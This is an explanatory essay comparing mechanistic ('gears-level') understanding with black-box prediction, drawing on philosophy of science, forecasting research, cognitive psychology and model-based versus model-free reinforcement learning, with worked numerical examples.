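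Friedman's best-known example is the leaves on a tree. Suppose each leaf positions itself as if it were trying to get as much sunlight as possible, given where the other leaves are. This predicts that leaves will be denser on the sunny side. Leaves don't try to do anything, but Friedman didn't think this was a reason to reject the hypothesis. He preferred to say that sunlight helps leaves grow, because this belongs to a theory that covers many more cases, not because it is more realistic.

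Friedman said much the same about the law of fall, which assumes a vacuum. The law works well for a heavy ball dropped from a roof but badly for a feather. He thought that asking whether the air is close enough to a vacuum only makes sense as a way of asking whether the law predicts well enough in the case at hand.

This view is right about what a theory is often for. A builder who wants to know how long a brick will take to fall doesn't need a better account of gravity. The view is less helpful to someone who has to make a prediction before dropping anything. Someone who knows that air slows a falling object by pushing against its surface can predict that the law of falling bodies will fail for an open umbrella, while someone who knows only where the law has worked so far has to test it.

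Friedman's standard is also harder to meet than it looks. If a theory must predict what will happen under a new policy, the Phillips curve fails, as Friedman later argued. He reached that conclusion before governments had tried such a policy, by thinking about how workers and employers would react to it. Predictive success may be the final test of a theory, but Friedman needed some idea of the mechanism to guess which theory would pass.

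### Is "gears-level" another word for "mechanistic"?

In 2021 a LessWrong reader proposed giving up the term "gears-level". The term had meant something more specific, such as "mechanistic" or "reductionist", in every case the reader could think of since Valentine's post. The reader granted that "gears-level" is probably easier to teach than "reductionist", but thought "reductionist" was simpler for anyone who already knows the word.

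Another reader answered that people sometimes call a model mechanistic when it is just one neat equation with no moving parts. Its user wouldn't know how to change the equation if the process behind it changed. The reader accepted that "mechanistic" could replace "gears-level" if it strictly meant the opposite of "black-box". A third participant raised the same objection as one of Wentworth's readers, that gears are themselves black boxes. A gearbox simulated in software, or in an imaginary universe without quantum physics, could have the same gears. So the definition also needs some idea of which insides are relevant.

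As the new mechanists use "mechanistic", it means nearly the same thing as "gears-level" when applied to machines and living things. Machamer and colleagues also describe something like Valentine's failure test. They write that when a prediction fails, researchers first try to find which part of the mechanism is at fault and then redesign that part.

A person can have a gears-level understanding of something that has no mechanistic explanation. A pupil who knows why we carry the one has a gears-level understanding of addition and passes all three of Valentine's tests, but no mechanism makes 25 and 18 add up to 43, because tens and ones don't push, bind or open anything. The two ideas also differ when a model is wrong. Craver denies that a false mechanism explains anything, whereas Valentine set accuracy aside when judging whether a model is gears-level.

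"Reductionist" is a worse substitute, because the new mechanists look at the larger system as well as the parts. Machamer and colleagues think we can't properly understand the sodium channel without knowing its role in sending signals between nerve cells, which knowing every atom of the channel might not reveal.

### How much detail

Even if knowing a system's parts helps us understand it, knowing more about them may not always help more. For example, the ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas to the amount of it, without describing individual molecules. A complete list of the positions and speeds of all the molecules in a balloon would be far longer than the law and would make the balloon harder to understand.

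*Understanding Abstracting Structural Explanations* discusses a similar case from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit. Someone heats a sealed flask of water until the glass cracks. One molecule struck the glass at the critical spot, but if it hadn't, another almost certainly would have. The rise in temperature explains why the flask cracked, because it made it very likely that some molecule would crack it. Naming the molecule adds nothing, unless we want to know why the flask cracked at that exact moment.

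The same article takes an example from Alan Garfinkel in which knowing more about one part can't answer the question. A teacher has decided to give a class of 50 students one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary gets the A. Her essay was thoughtful and well researched, but the best essay that got a B may have been too. To explain her grade, we have to know about the rule and the other essays.

As Hochstein reports, the mechanists David Kaplan and Craver proposed that a model explains more as more of its variables correspond to real parts and causes. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta objected that some models of the brain explain by leaving the parts out. These models show that a certain computation is an efficient way to do a job, whichever cells carry it out. Kaplan and Craver answered that they had only meant *relevant* details. Craver had already written that a complete description of a mechanism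 would be "utterly unilluminating" to human beings.

Their answer works for the gas. The explanation of its temperature still mentions molecules, but needs only their number, mass and average speed. The ideal gas law on its own leaves out their mass and speed, and as a black-box model it doesn't explain why heating a gas raises its pressure. So the example shows that we can drop most of the detail, not that we can drop the mechanism. The answer works less well for Chirimuuta's models, which seem to address a different question. They explain why a circuit with that job would be arranged that way, which a description of the cells doesn't.

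In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) imagine that scientists could record every detail of a brain's activity and change any part of it at will. Many philosophers and scientists have argued that even then we would probably be very far from understanding how people think, because a good explanation would describe the brain at a higher level.

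Geiger and colleagues propose a way to check whether a higher-level description of a system is faithful. One can change the detailed system, see what happens and translate the result into the terms of the higher-level description. One can also translate the change first, then work out its effect from the higher-level description alone. If the description is faithful, both methods should give the same answer.

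One example is a small artificial neural network of thirteen numbers, four of which are inputs. In a short description, the network computes whether the first two inputs match, whether the last two match, and whether those two answers are the same. If the inputs are 1, 0, 1 and 0, neither pair matches, so the answers are the same. An experimenter then leaves the inputs alone but resets two numbers inside the network to what they would be if the first pair matched. According to the description, the two answers should now differ, and the network's output changes accordingly. The description gives the right result for this intervention even though it leaves out four of the thirteen numbers.

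The causal check depends on which translations we allow. Philosophers have long worried that, with a loose enough translation, almost any physical system would count as carrying out almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues don't think the check alone removes this worry. They argue that the best way to make progress on it is to look at how well a description helps us generalise and predict.

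## What knowledge of mechanisms costs, and when black-box prediction does better

Learning how a system works takes time, and someone who needs only one answer may spend more time on it than it saves. Wentworth argues in *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments* that a gears-level model takes a lot of work to build but then makes each later job easier. Whether it is worth building depends on how many later jobs there are.

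### Paying once or paying every time

In Wentworth's maze, finding the chain of walls with a single gap could easily take as long as solving the maze. A person who has to get through only once may as well try paths. But the gap stays in the same place when the start and finish move, so someone who has to solve the maze many times can keep using it.

Wentworth's business example is an online company that refinances car loans and wants more customers. Its marketing team could test hundreds of combinations of wording, pictures, page layouts and spending, and keep whichever works best. The team doesn't have to know who the customers are or what they want. Or the team could buy anonymous records from a credit agency and study the borrowers. It might learn, for example, that people with poor credit usually either go bankrupt or greatly improve their credit score within two years of taking a loan.

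Testing is cheaper because the software is standard, and the team can use a winning advertisement immediately, whereas someone has to think of a use for a fact about borrowers. But the team can only test advertisements it has thought of. The two-year pattern could give it a new idea, such as writing to borrowers two years after they took out their loans.

Test results also stop applying when conditions change. If the company moves its advertisements to another website, different people see them and the team has to test again. And testing can raise the number being measured without getting the company more of what it wants. The advertisement that gets the most clicks may be attracting people who don't have a car loan.

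Suppose retesting takes 2 days for each change of website. Studying the borrowers takes 20 days, after which the team needs only half a day to adapt to each change. After *n* changes, the costs in days are:

testing = 2*n*
studying the borrowers = 20 + 0.5*n*

After 13 changes, testing has taken 26 days and the study 26.5. After 14, the figures are 28 and 27, so the study takes less time from the 14th change on. Wentworth adds that gears-level work is riskier. If the 20 days have only an even chance of producing anything usable, and the team otherwise goes back to testing, the study takes an expected 20 + 1.25*n* days and saves time on average only from the 27th change on.

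A start-up with six months of money left should keep testing. Wentworth contrasts it with a thousand-year-old vampire, who would care only about knowledge that lasts.

He says that gears-level insights "tend to be permanent", which is true of the maze but doubtful for the borrowers. A new bankruptcy law could end the two-year pattern, much as changing expectations shifted the Phillips curve. The pattern is also only a regularity in the records and doesn't explain why some borrowers recover and others don't. If the team had to redo its study after every ten changes, the study would take 25 days each time and testing only 20, so the study would never save time.

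People often optimise a system without learning how it works. Wentworth describes an experiment in which groups moved weights on a wheel to make it roll down a ramp as fast as possible. They often found the best settings by trial and error, but got little better at predicting how other settings would perform. They had only one wheel and one ramp, so they had little reason to learn more. He expects people would learn more if they had to find good settings quickly for many different wheels, but he cites no test of this.

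Black-box knowledge can also be better than an incomplete model. Indigenous South Americans developed a long, elaborate way of preparing manioc, a starchy crop, that removed the cyanide in it, without knowing the chemistry. When the Portuguese introduced manioc to Africa, they left out these apparently pointless steps, and people who ate a lot of it over many years fell ill without an obvious cause. Scientists eventually connected the illness to cyanide, and can now test a single dish, check a new recipe or breed safer plants. The traditional method gave people no way to do these things, but it had protected them for centuries before scientists could do them.

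### Why a true model can predict worse than a false one

A model that leaves out a real cause can predict better than one that includes it, even if both are free. This is because people usually have to estimate the size of each cause's effect from limited data. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, uses a standard way of splitting up a forecast's expected squared error:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

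Noise is the scatter that would remain even if the model were correct and its numbers exact. Bias is again the average error, here over all the samples the forecaster might have drawn. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to another.

Suppose a bakery sells an average of 101 loaves on days when the nearby school is open and 99 on days when it is closed. The school is open half the time. Other influences make sales vary with a standard deviation of 10 loaves, so the noise variance is 100. One forecaster ignores the school and predicts the average of all past days. Another knows that the school matters and also estimates its effect.

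| Days of records | Model | Noise | Bias² | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | School left out | 100 | 1 | 5 | 106 |
| 20 | School included | 100 | 0 | 10 | 110 |
| 400 | School left out | 100 | 1 | 0.25 | 101.25 |
| 400 | School included | 100 | 0 | 0.5 | 100.5 |

With 20 days of records, the false model predicts better. It is always wrong by one loaf, but the other forecaster's estimate of the school's effect is usually wrong by more than that. The two models predict equally well with 100 days of records, and with 400 the estimate is accurate enough that the true model predicts better.

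In general, leaving out one variable improves the predictions when

σ² > *b*² × *S*

Here σ² is the noise and *b* is the variable's true effect. To find *S*, we take the part of the variable that the model's other variables can't predict, square it for each record and add up the squares. In the bakery *S* equals the number of days, so the rule requires fewer than 100 days.

Shmueli lists the situations that favour the simpler model: noisy data, a small effect, closely correlated variables, and either few records or a left-out variable that hardly varies. Each raises the left side of the inequality or lowers the right side. Correlation matters because a variable that moves with the others adds little information. If the bakery model included the day of the week, for instance, it would already contain most of the information about whether the school was open.

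The true model predicts badly here because the baker has to estimate the size of the effect from the same few days of sales. If he learned it another way, perhaps by counting the pupils who come in, he could put it into the model without estimating it. With 20 days of records, his expected error would then be 105, lower than that of either forecaster. A true model that predicts badly can therefore predict well once the size of an effect is measured separately.

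A forecaster may also want variables that a student of causes has to leave out. Shmueli describes a study in which researchers examined how a seller's choices affect the final price in 461 eBay coin auctions. They left out the number of bidders because those choices affect it too. But someone forecasting the price halfway through an auction should include the number of bidders so far.

Researchers often assume that a model that explains well will also predict well. Shmueli reports that a search of 1,072 papers in two leading information systems journals found 52 empirical papers that claimed to predict something, but only seven of them had properly built or tested a model for prediction.

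Still, predictive success can help to choose between explanations when their causal assumptions are right. *Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation* (2022) compares statistical models that share causal assumptions. When those assumptions introduced no bias, the models that predicted new data better also tended to estimate the causal effect better. When the assumptions did introduce bias, better prediction sometimes went with better estimates and sometimes with worse ones, so predictive success can't show that a model's causal assumptions are right.

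### Experts, formulas and large theories

The largest body of evidence for black-box prediction comes from studies that compare experts with formulas. In a typical study, a clinician and a formula predict the same outcome, such as relapse, for the same patients. The clinician weighs the information by judgement, while the formula uses fixed weights, often calculated from earlier cases.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about human health and behaviour with those of formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, and the experts did substantially better in 6–16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. The formulas kept their advantage across tasks and levels of expert experience. The experts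 did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview, although one might expect an interview to show them the most about what goes on inside a patient.

*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), a later review of 67 studies of mental health practitioners from 56 years of research, also found that statistical methods were more accurate than the practitioners' judgment, but only somewhat.

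These studies compare ways of combining information, so they are only indirect evidence about knowledge of mechanisms. A clinician may have no gears-level model of relapse, and the person who built the formula may have used one to decide what to measure. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who started this line of research, also described a case where a formula should be overruled. The formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows how people get to cinemas will reject the prediction, even if none of the cases used to build the formula involved a broken leg. However, experts tend to think they have found such exceptions more often than they really have.

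Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) bears more directly on whether theories help. Over about two decades, Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They usually gave probabilities for three outcomes, such as a country's growth rising, falling or staying about the same. He also asked about their style of thinking. Some were "hedgehogs", who explained most events by one large theory, and others were "foxes", who drew on many smaller ideas and were quicker to doubt them.

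The foxes forecast better than the hedgehogs, who did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own field, where they had the most facts to fit to their theory. But in every field, the experts failed to clearly beat crude rules that extrapolated from the recent past.

This is good evidence against relying on a single theory of politics. It is weaker evidence against gears-level understanding, since a large theory doesn't have to describe mechanisms. A theory that can explain both an alliance's survival and its collapse is easy to vary, in Deutsch's sense, and an expert can hold it for decades without having to work out what it predicts. Tetlock measured how people thought but didn't sort their theories by whether they described mechanisms.

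### The outside view and the choice of comparison class

Taking the outside view means predicting from similar cases alone, without considering how the case at hand works. Suppose a translator plans a new book chapter by chapter and expects to finish in 10 weeks. She also expected each of her last six books to take 10 weeks, but they took 15 on average, so the outside-view forecast for the new book is 15 weeks.

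The right prediction is less clear if her last two novels took 9 weeks and her last two books by this author took 22. All of these are similar cases, and someone who wants a particular answer can choose the class that gives it. People on LessWrong call this "reference class tennis". The critics who doubted that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story would do any good could compare it with other fan fiction, while an admirer could compare it with novels that changed their readers' lives.

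Demski (2017), in *Gears Level & Policy Level*, objects that people also tend to treat the figure for similar cases as their final estimate when they should start from it. He thinks the most useful part of the record is the difference between what a person expected and what happened, because it can correct a detailed plan without replacing it. The translator's books have taken 50% longer than she planned, so she could multiply the time in each new plan by 1.5.

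Demski thinks even this isn't enough, because someone who keeps making plans and correcting them has to believe each plan while knowing it is wrong. He suggests making a gears-level model of one's own errors. The translator might look through her diary and find that four of the five extra weeks usually went on answering an editor's questions. She should then expect to need about 11 weeks if the new publisher never sends questions and about 19 if it sends twice as many as usual, whereas the simple correction gives 15 in both cases.

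The same approach applies to opinions. A person who tends to reject criticism from people he dislikes could adopt a rule of believing it a little more than he wants to. Demski would prefer him to judge the criticism on its merits, or write it down for later if he can't do that now. Demski accepts that the simple rule may be best when the matter isn't worth much thought.

One reader objected that the same dispute returns in another form, since people can say that they are bad at planning except in cases like this one. Demski agreed that some of the problem remains, but said that we can ask anyone who claims such an exception what mechanism explains it. That helps, although the translator is explaining her errors with the same judgement that produced them. The quiet publisher may be another reason for optimism like those that have misled her six times. She should record both forecasts for her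 next few books and see which is more accurate.

Other readers defended simple corrections with examples from software. Some teams estimate each task as consistently as they can, then add a correction for the whole project. Nobody can say which task a surprise will delay, but the total delay over several months can be fairly steady. Another reader recommended planning eight tasks of three weeks with 24 weeks in reserve, instead of eight tasks of six weeks. Both plans come to 48 weeks, but in this reader's experience teams finish sooner under the first, because people with spare weeks on a task tend to turn to other work. Nobody offered a controlled comparison, but the argument for correcting the project as a whole is sound where delays are numerous, small and mostly unrelated.

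### How much people think they understand

Anyone deciding whether to study a mechanism also has to judge how much of it they already know, and people judge this badly. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this in experiments they published in 2002, which *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes step by step:

1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
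2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of these work.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding of the items again.

In several experiments, people rated their understanding of something lower after trying to explain it than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this initial overestimate "the illusion of explanatory depth". It was larger for mechanisms than for facts (such as the names of capital cities), film plots, or procedures (such as cooking pasta).

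One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts work. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that ordinary English doesn't distinguish the two. Someone trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests another cause, which is that people may feel they know whatever they could easily look up.

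The ratings may drop partly because failing to explain one thing, such as a zip, makes people less confident about everything, and not only because they discover gaps in that particular explanation. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one thing also lowers people's ratings of how well they understand unrelated things.

Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes laypeople's explanations as coarse and full of gaps, and cites recent views that much the same is true of scientists. In his view, science still works because scientists learn to use what other people understand. This also divides the work of building gears-level models among many people, since a chemist can use a thermometer without being able to build one.

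### Whether explaining a policy moderates opinion

If people hold strong opinions partly because they overrate their understanding, making them explain a policy might moderate their views. *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) tested this on Americans recruited online.

In their first experiment, 198 people rated their understanding of six policies, including a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, and then explained how two of them work. Their average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a 7-point scale. The researchers measured how extreme an opinion was by its distance (at most 3) from the middle of another 7-point scale. Among the 87 people who gave their opinions both before and after explaining, the average distance fell from 1.41 to 1.28.

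The second experiment, with 112 people in the analysis, compared explaining how a policy works with listing reasons for one's position on it. Explaining made opinions more moderate, while listing reasons left them unchanged. This fits the idea that a person can give reasons, such as a value or a general principle, without knowing what a policy would do.

In the third experiment, 92 people could give a 20-cent bonus to a group that campaigned on the issue. Among people with the strongest opinions, those who had explained the policy were less likely to donate than those who had listed reasons.

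These effects on opinion were small, and later studies did not reproduce them. In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) ran preregistered replications of the second experiment, with 306 and then 405 people, and of the third, with 343. Participants again reported less understanding after explaining a policy, but their opinions didn't become more moderate. In *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024) studied 5,139 people in Hong Kong after its period of political conflict, and found that opinions were more extreme when people set out their understanding of a policy.

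The Hong Kong study covered more controversial issues, so it isn't a direct test of what Americans think about a flat tax. The American replications are harder to dismiss, because each had at least about three times as many people as the experiment it repeated. Trying to explain a policy does seem to make people notice that they don't know how it works, but they can apparently go on supporting or opposing it as strongly as before.

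## Choosing by a model and choosing by stored values

How someone chooses is a separate question from what they understand. Reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent (a person, animal or computer program) can learn from rewards to act well, precisely defines model-based and model-free choice. The agent either works out the consequences of its actions (model-based) or relies on stored values (model-free).

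### Where the values come from

Reinforcement learning describes the agent's situation as a state, *s*. The agent takes an action, *a*, receives a numerical reward, *r*, and enters a new state, *s*′. Many actions earn a reward of 0. Later rewards count for less, so the agent multiplies each one by a discount factor, γ (gamma), for every step it has to wait. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later.

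The value of an action, Q(*s*, *a*), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then continues as well as possible. If an agent knew these values, its policy (the rule that gives an action for each situation) could simply be to take the action with the highest value.

A model-free agent stores an estimate of each value and corrects it after every action. The best-known way to do this is Q-learning:

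new Q(*s*, *a*) = old Q(*s*, *a*) + α × [*r* + γ × max Q(*s*′, *a*′) − old Q(*s*, *a*)]

*a*′ stands for any action available in the new state, and "max" picks the highest stored value among them. The reward plus this discounted value is the agent's new evidence about what the action was worth. Subtracting the old estimate gives the prediction error, which is positive if the outcome was better than expected. The learning rate, α (alpha), lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the error the agent corrects at once. Researchers who study people often use a variant called SARSA(λ). *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* gives a version in which the prediction error uses the value of the action the person takes next, not the best one available.

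A model-based agent stores what its actions lead to, and computes their values when it needs them:

Q(*s*, *a*) = Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × [R(*s*′) + γ × max Q(*s*′, *a*′)]

P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the transition probability, the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. R(*s*′) is the reward for arriving there, and Σ means adding up the results for every state that might come next. The agent computes the Q on the right, rather than looking up a stored number, by applying the same equation to the next state, then to the state after that, until it reaches the end of the task.

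Planning can take a lot of work. With two actions available at each step, there are 1,024 possible sequences of ten actions and more than a million of twenty. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) compare planning to searching a branching tree of possible futures. They call the alternative "caching", because the agent stores a single number that summarises the whole future and only has to look it up.

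### The lever and the chain

Suppose a rat can press a lever for food worth 10 or pull a chain for water worth 6. Either action ends the trial, so there are no later rewards to discount. After long training, the cached values are 10 and 6, and the rat presses the lever. An experimenter then makes the food worthless to the rat in a different place, away from the lever and chain. Psychologists use this procedure to test for habits.

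A planner knows that the lever gives food and that food is now worth 0. The lever is therefore worth 1 × 0 = 0 and the chain 1 × 6 = 6, so the planner pulls the chain at the first opportunity.

A learner with cached values still has a 10 stored for the lever, because the update rule changes that number only when the rat presses. Each press now earns 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the prediction error takes away a tenth of the stored value each time:

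10 → 9 → 8.1 → 7.29 → 6.56 → 5.90

After four presses, the lever still has a higher value than the chain. The learner switches to the chain only after the fifth press lowers the lever's value to 5.9.

A learning rate of 0.5 would lower the lever's stored value to 5 after one press. But this learner would also abandon a good lever that had jammed once. A lower rate makes it less sensitive to accidents like that, but also slower to respond to real changes.

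The learner can't subtract the food's value from the lever's value because, as Drummond and Niv explain in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, it never stored what the total was made of. A stored 10 could stand for food worth 10, or for food worth 4 and water worth 6.

The planner doesn't need to know much either, only that pressing the lever gives food, not how. That is a black-box model, so choosing by a model doesn't require gears-level understanding. But a technician who saw someone cut the wire between the lever and the food hopper could set the chance of food to 0 before anyone pressed the lever. A planner that didn't know how the lever worked would go on expecting food until it pressed the lever and got none.

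### Which estimate to trust

An agent that has both kinds of estimate needs a way to choose between them when they disagree. Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that each system in the brain works out a value for an action and also a variance, which measures how far off that value might be. In their theory, the brain uses the value with the smaller variance, even if it is the lower of the two.

Planning has the advantage early on because it makes better use of experience. Suppose a rat has to press a lever and then go to a tray to collect food worth 10. All its cached values start at 0, γ is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1. On the first trial, the value of going to the tray rises from 0 to 1. The value of pressing the lever stays at 0 because going to the tray was still valued at 0 when the rat pressed. On the second trial, the lever's value rises to only 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.09. A planner that noted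 both steps on the first trial, and took them to be typical, would already value pressing the lever at 9.

Stored values become more accurate over time, so the errors in planning matter more. A planner can't follow every branch of a large decision tree and its model is never exact, so each extra step it looks ahead adds some error, while looking up a stored value adds none. Neither system's estimates ever become completely certain, because the task may change and old experience may no longer apply.

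Daw and colleagues simulated an agent that had both a planning system and a system of cached values. Early in training, planning controlled both pressing the lever and going to the food tray. After long training, cached values controlled the lever press, which was two steps from the food, while planning still controlled going to the tray, which was one step away. When the task had two actions that earned different foods, planning kept control of the lever press too, because the agent's experience was spread over more actions and the cached values improved more slowly. These results roughly match how rats behave after short and long training.

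Drummond and Niv illustrate the two ways of choosing with expert chess. In the middle of a game, players seldom look many moves ahead and instead rely on knowing which positions tend to be good. Near the end, with fewer moves left, they can work through all the sequences that matter.

After long training, the lever's cached value has a small variance because so many presses support it. Making the food worthless somewhere else doesn't change that variance, so under this rule the agent acts on the cached value of 10 and disregards the planner's correct value of 0. The theory has to produce this result to explain why well-trained animals often keep pressing. But an ideal agent would become less sure of any stored value that the change in the food might affect. To do that, it would have to know that the lever gives food, and only the planner contains that information.

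### The two-step task

In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) found a way to look for both kinds of choice in people without making any reward worthless. Seventeen adults each played 201 rounds of a game in a brain scanner. In each round they chose between two symbols, and their choice led to one of two further pairs of symbols, here called the pink pair and the blue pair. They then chose a symbol from that pair and either won money or didn't.

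One of the starting symbols led to the pink pair 70% of the time and to the blue pair 30% of the time, and the other did the reverse. These chances never changed. Players knew that each symbol had a usual destination, but had to discover which pair it was. The chance of winning with each of the four final symbols drifted slowly between 25% and 75%, so players always had something to learn.

Rounds with a rare transition show the difference between the two methods. Suppose you choose the left symbol, which usually leads to pink, but this time it leads to blue and you win. An agent that stores values becomes more likely to choose left again, because that choice ended in a reward. A planner learns that blue is better than it thought, so it becomes more likely to choose right, which usually leads to blue.

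To put numbers on this, suppose the best symbol in each pair seemed to have a 50% chance of paying, and the win raises the blue one to 60%. The planner now values its starting choices as follows:

left = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53
right = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

The table shows how each kind of agent should respond to the four possible kinds of round.

| Last round | Agent with stored values | Planner |
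|---|---|---|
| Usual destination, won | More likely to repeat its first choice | More likely to repeat |
| Usual destination, lost | Less likely | Less likely |
| Rare destination, won | More likely | Less likely |
| Rare destination, lost | Less likely | More likely |

As a group, the players showed both patterns. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as it would for someone using stored values. But the effect depended on whether that choice had led to its usual destination, which someone using only stored values would ignore. The effect of winning was positive in 14 of the 17 players, the dependence on destination, a sign of planning, was positive in 10, and both were positive in seven.

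The researchers also fitted a formula that blends two values for each starting symbol:

value used = *w* × planned value + (1 − *w*) × stored value

The median weight on planning, *w*, was 0.39, which left 0.61 for stored values. The formula mixes the two values in every round, so *w* is not the share of rounds in which people planned.

Drummond and Niv describe later experiments in which people planned less in this game when they were under stress or had to do a second task. Young children mostly showed the pattern of stored values, and planning increased through adolescence. Drummond and Niv suggest that stress and distraction make planning less accurate, so the brain relies on it less. The drop in planning fits the theory of uncertainty, but it would also fit a simpler account in which people who are short of attention can't plan as much.

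### Planners with the wrong model

All these results depend on telling planners from other learners by their choices. This is hard if a planner has misunderstood the game.

Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare came across this problem while studying habits. According to their post *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, people playing their version of the game responded to rewards in ways that neither kind of learning could explain. They concluded that the players had misunderstood the rules. When they then replaced the abstract instructions with a story in which events had physical causes, to their surprise all evidence of model-free learning disappeared.

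In one story the players were musicians who travelled by magic carpet to play for genies on two mountains, and in another they flew spaceships. Both stories gave a reason for the rare transitions. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) reported preliminary figures. The median weight on planning was 0.76 among the 21 people given the carpet story and 0.79 among the 24 given the spaceship story. In the published paper, *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) concluded that people who get more detailed instructions make mainly model-based choices, with little if any simple model-free influence.

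They also simulated planners with mistaken ideas about the game. One of these planners learned a lot from rounds with the usual destination (a learning rate of 0.8) and little from rounds with a rare one (0.2). Suppose it values every final symbol at 0.5 and then wins:

- After the usual destination, the winning symbol's value rises to 0.9. The starting choice that led there is now worth 0.78 and the other 0.62, a lead of 0.16.
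- After a rare destination, the winning symbol's value rises only to 0.6. The starting choice is now worth 0.53 and the other 0.57, so it is behind by 0.04.

On average, then, winning makes this agent repeat its choice. For a planner with a single learning rate of 0.5, the lead would be 0.10 in one case and −0.10 in the other, so the two would cancel. The standard analysis therefore classifies the agent with two learning rates as partly model-free, although it only plans.

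Researchers can also mistake model-free choice for planning. In *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) showed that, after certain small changes to the game's design, purely model-free agents produce the pattern researchers take as a sign of planning.

Not every study has found that people mainly plan. When other researchers repeated the carpet version with 59 people, they again found a mixture, even after leaving out those who failed questions about the rules. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025) reports a mixture among people with alcohol use disorder, with an average weight of 0.63 on planning. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025) reports no sign of planning in the two-step task among either patients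 with brain damage or healthy people, though both groups chose better than chance. The same patients were clearly worse than healthy people at planning in four-in-a-row, a harder game, so the two-step task seems to have missed a real difference.

A low weight on planning doesn't show that someone lacks a model of the game. Konovalov and Krajbich (2020), in *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, tracked people's mouse movements and found signs that they knew the structure of a task but didn't use it to choose. They may have had little reason to use this knowledge. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original game hardly rewarded planning, and that researchers later designed a version that rewards it more.

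People seem to adjust how much they plan. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn which kind of choice to use, and concluded that the demands of the environment guide them. *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality* (2026) found that its 92 participants relied less on planning when choosing for somebody else.

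That last experiment used a version of the game without rare transitions. Each spaceship always flies to the same planet, and the reward on each planet drifts. If a ship takes you to a planet where the reward has become high, a planner can immediately choose any other ship that goes there. Someone with only stored values has to try each ship separately. This design avoids misunderstandings about rare transitions, but players still have to remember where every ship goes.

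Together, the experiments show that people often use knowledge of how a task works. They don't reliably measure how much, because the same formula gives very different weights under different instructions and game designs. The effect of the stories also suggests that people find a model easier to use when they know why things happen and not just how often, although the new instructions may have been clearer in other ways too.

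### Between storing and planning

An agent can also store something other than a value or a full model. One possibility is the successor representation, which records how often the agent can expect to visit each future state, with later visits discounted:

Q(*s*, *a*) = Σ M(*s*, *a*, *s*′) × R(*s*′)

M(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the expected discounted number of visits to state *s*′ after taking action *a* in state *s*. The agent can learn these numbers from experience, much as it learns cached values. It separately stores R(*s*′), the current reward in state *s*′.

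To see how this differs from planning, suppose the lever opens a door to the left-hand room and the chain opens a door to the right-hand room. A passage leads from the left-hand room to food worth 10, and another leads from the right-hand room to water worth 6. Ignoring the discount, the successor representation stores "one visit to food" for the lever and "one visit to water" for the chain. If food becomes worthless, multiplying these visits by the new rewards gives 0 for the lever and 6 for the chain, so the agent pulls the chain at once.

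Now suppose the food keeps its value, but someone swaps the passages. The rat learns this after being placed directly in each room. A planner combines what it already knew about the doors with what it just learned about the passages, and infers that the chain now leads to food. The successor representation for the lever still predicts a visit to food, because the rat hasn't pressed the lever since the change.

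| Agent | Food becomes worthless | Passages swap |
|---|---|---|
| Cached values | Keeps pressing the lever | Keeps pressing the lever |
| Successor representation | Switches to the chain at once | Keeps pressing the lever |
| Planner | Switches to the chain at once | Switches to the chain at once |

The successor representation predicts where an action will lead but leaves out the route, so an agent using it can't recalculate if part of the route changes. This makes it neither model-based nor model-free in the usual sense. Some experiments suggest that people's choices have a similar limitation, adjusting more easily to new rewards than to a new sequence of events.

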